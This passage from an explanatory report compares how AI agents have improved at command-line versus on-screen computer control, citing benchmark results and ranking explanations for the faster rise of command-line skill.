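Zhou and colleagues' experiment removes most of these differences, and its result depends on the quality of the commands. Agents using the screen did better than agents using the original commands, but worse than agents using the repaired ones. Even after the repairs, GPT-5.5 passed only 35% of web tasks with commands, while GPT-5.4 passed 88% on the screen. The experiment compares agents at a single time, so it doesn't show which kind of control was improving faster.

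Screen control seems to be catching up. In summer 2025, the best system on OSWorld-Verified, which could write code, scored 17 points higher than the best general-purpose model. By August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a single run without a coding tool or text descriptions of the screen, while the best system of any kind scored 90.2%. In log-odds, the lead had fallen from 0.68 to 0.40. But OSWorld-Verified tasks are short, and on harder tests the newest models with scores for both kinds of control still improved more on the command line.

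### Which explanations have the most support?

The table ranks the explanations by how well the evidence supports them as reasons for the faster rise since late 2025, not for the early lead.

| Rank | Explanation | Support for the faster rise | Support for the early lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practice is cheaper | Moderate, but indirect | Weak |
| 2 | Companies put coding first | Some, mainly from timing | Weak |
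| 3 | One command replaces many clicks | Weak | Strong |
| 4 | Models learned from text and code | Weak | Moderate |
| 5 | Items are hard to find on a screen | Very weak | Strong |

The first two explanations, cheaper practice and company priorities, are hard to separate, because a company that puts coding first will also build more terminal tasks, and cheap tasks make coding a more attractive priority. Cheaper practice ranks higher because there is experimental evidence that training makes a model much better at using commands, whereas the case for company priorities rests on one recollection and the dates of a few products. The way the benchmarks were built could account for some of the gap whichever explanation is right, especially on OSWorld 2.0. A fairer comparison would be to train two copies of a model on the same jobs with the same budget, one through the terminal and one through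 the screen, and measure how fast each improved.
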